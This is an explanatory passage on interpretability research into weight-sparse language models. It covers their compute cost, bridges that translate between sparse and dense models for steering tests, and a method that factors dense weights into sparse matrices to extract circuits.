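Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The OpenAI team think the disadvantage is fundamental and sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the project calls having to train a new model a downside, which the team accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

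In the original study, the OpenAI team also couldn't keep the models easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still call this a challenge. The 20 tasks are simple choices in Python. In the harder ones, a concept is often spread across several nodes that also have other functions. The OpenAI team suggest that a little superposition may always be useful to a network, or that much wider sparse models would remove it. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

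### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be more useful if researchers could also use it to explain a dense model that people already use. The OpenAI team tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. One part of each bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another part translates from sparse to dense. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of combinations of the two models, such as the first layers of one followed by the remaining layers of the other.

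In the first test, the team changed the sparse model's coordinate for quote type from "double" to "single" and used the bridge to translate the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a coordinate for whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had a similar but weaker effect.

So researchers can use a readable unit in the sparse model to find a change that steers the dense model. But as with the directions that Makelov and colleagues studied, a change in output doesn't prove that the dense model normally uses the same mechanism. The team describe these results as preliminary, and both tests used four-layer models.

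### Sparse factors for existing weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing dense model instead of training a sparse one. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

The product introduces intermediate units, each of which reads a few input coordinates through A and writes to a few output coordinates through B. A unit that reads ten coordinates and writes to ten others uses 20 weights but fills in 100 entries of W, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one. The method chooses A and B to give nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of the model's own activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

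Yan and colleagues compared the result with transcoders and another method that breaks weights into components, matching the methods so that each replacement affected the model's predictions about equally. Their method used less than 1% as much data and needed fewer edges to reach the same circuit scores. As a control, they tested dense factors that reproduce W exactly, and concluded that the advantage comes from sparse connections and not just from splitting the matrix in two. This again suggests that the number of connections affects the size of an explanation.

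The largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, in which they replaced only one MLP matrix. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, after training the nonzero entries further to stop errors from building up. The circuit scores compare each circuit with the replacement model, so they don't include the difference between the replacement and the original.

The intermediate units are linear. They give a shorter description of how information enters or leaves a layer, but the original neurons still do the nonlinear part of the computation. Where a matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream, the description also depends on the stream's coordinates, which are somewhat arbitrary. A small number of edges there may therefore partly reflect the coordinates that training happened to produce.
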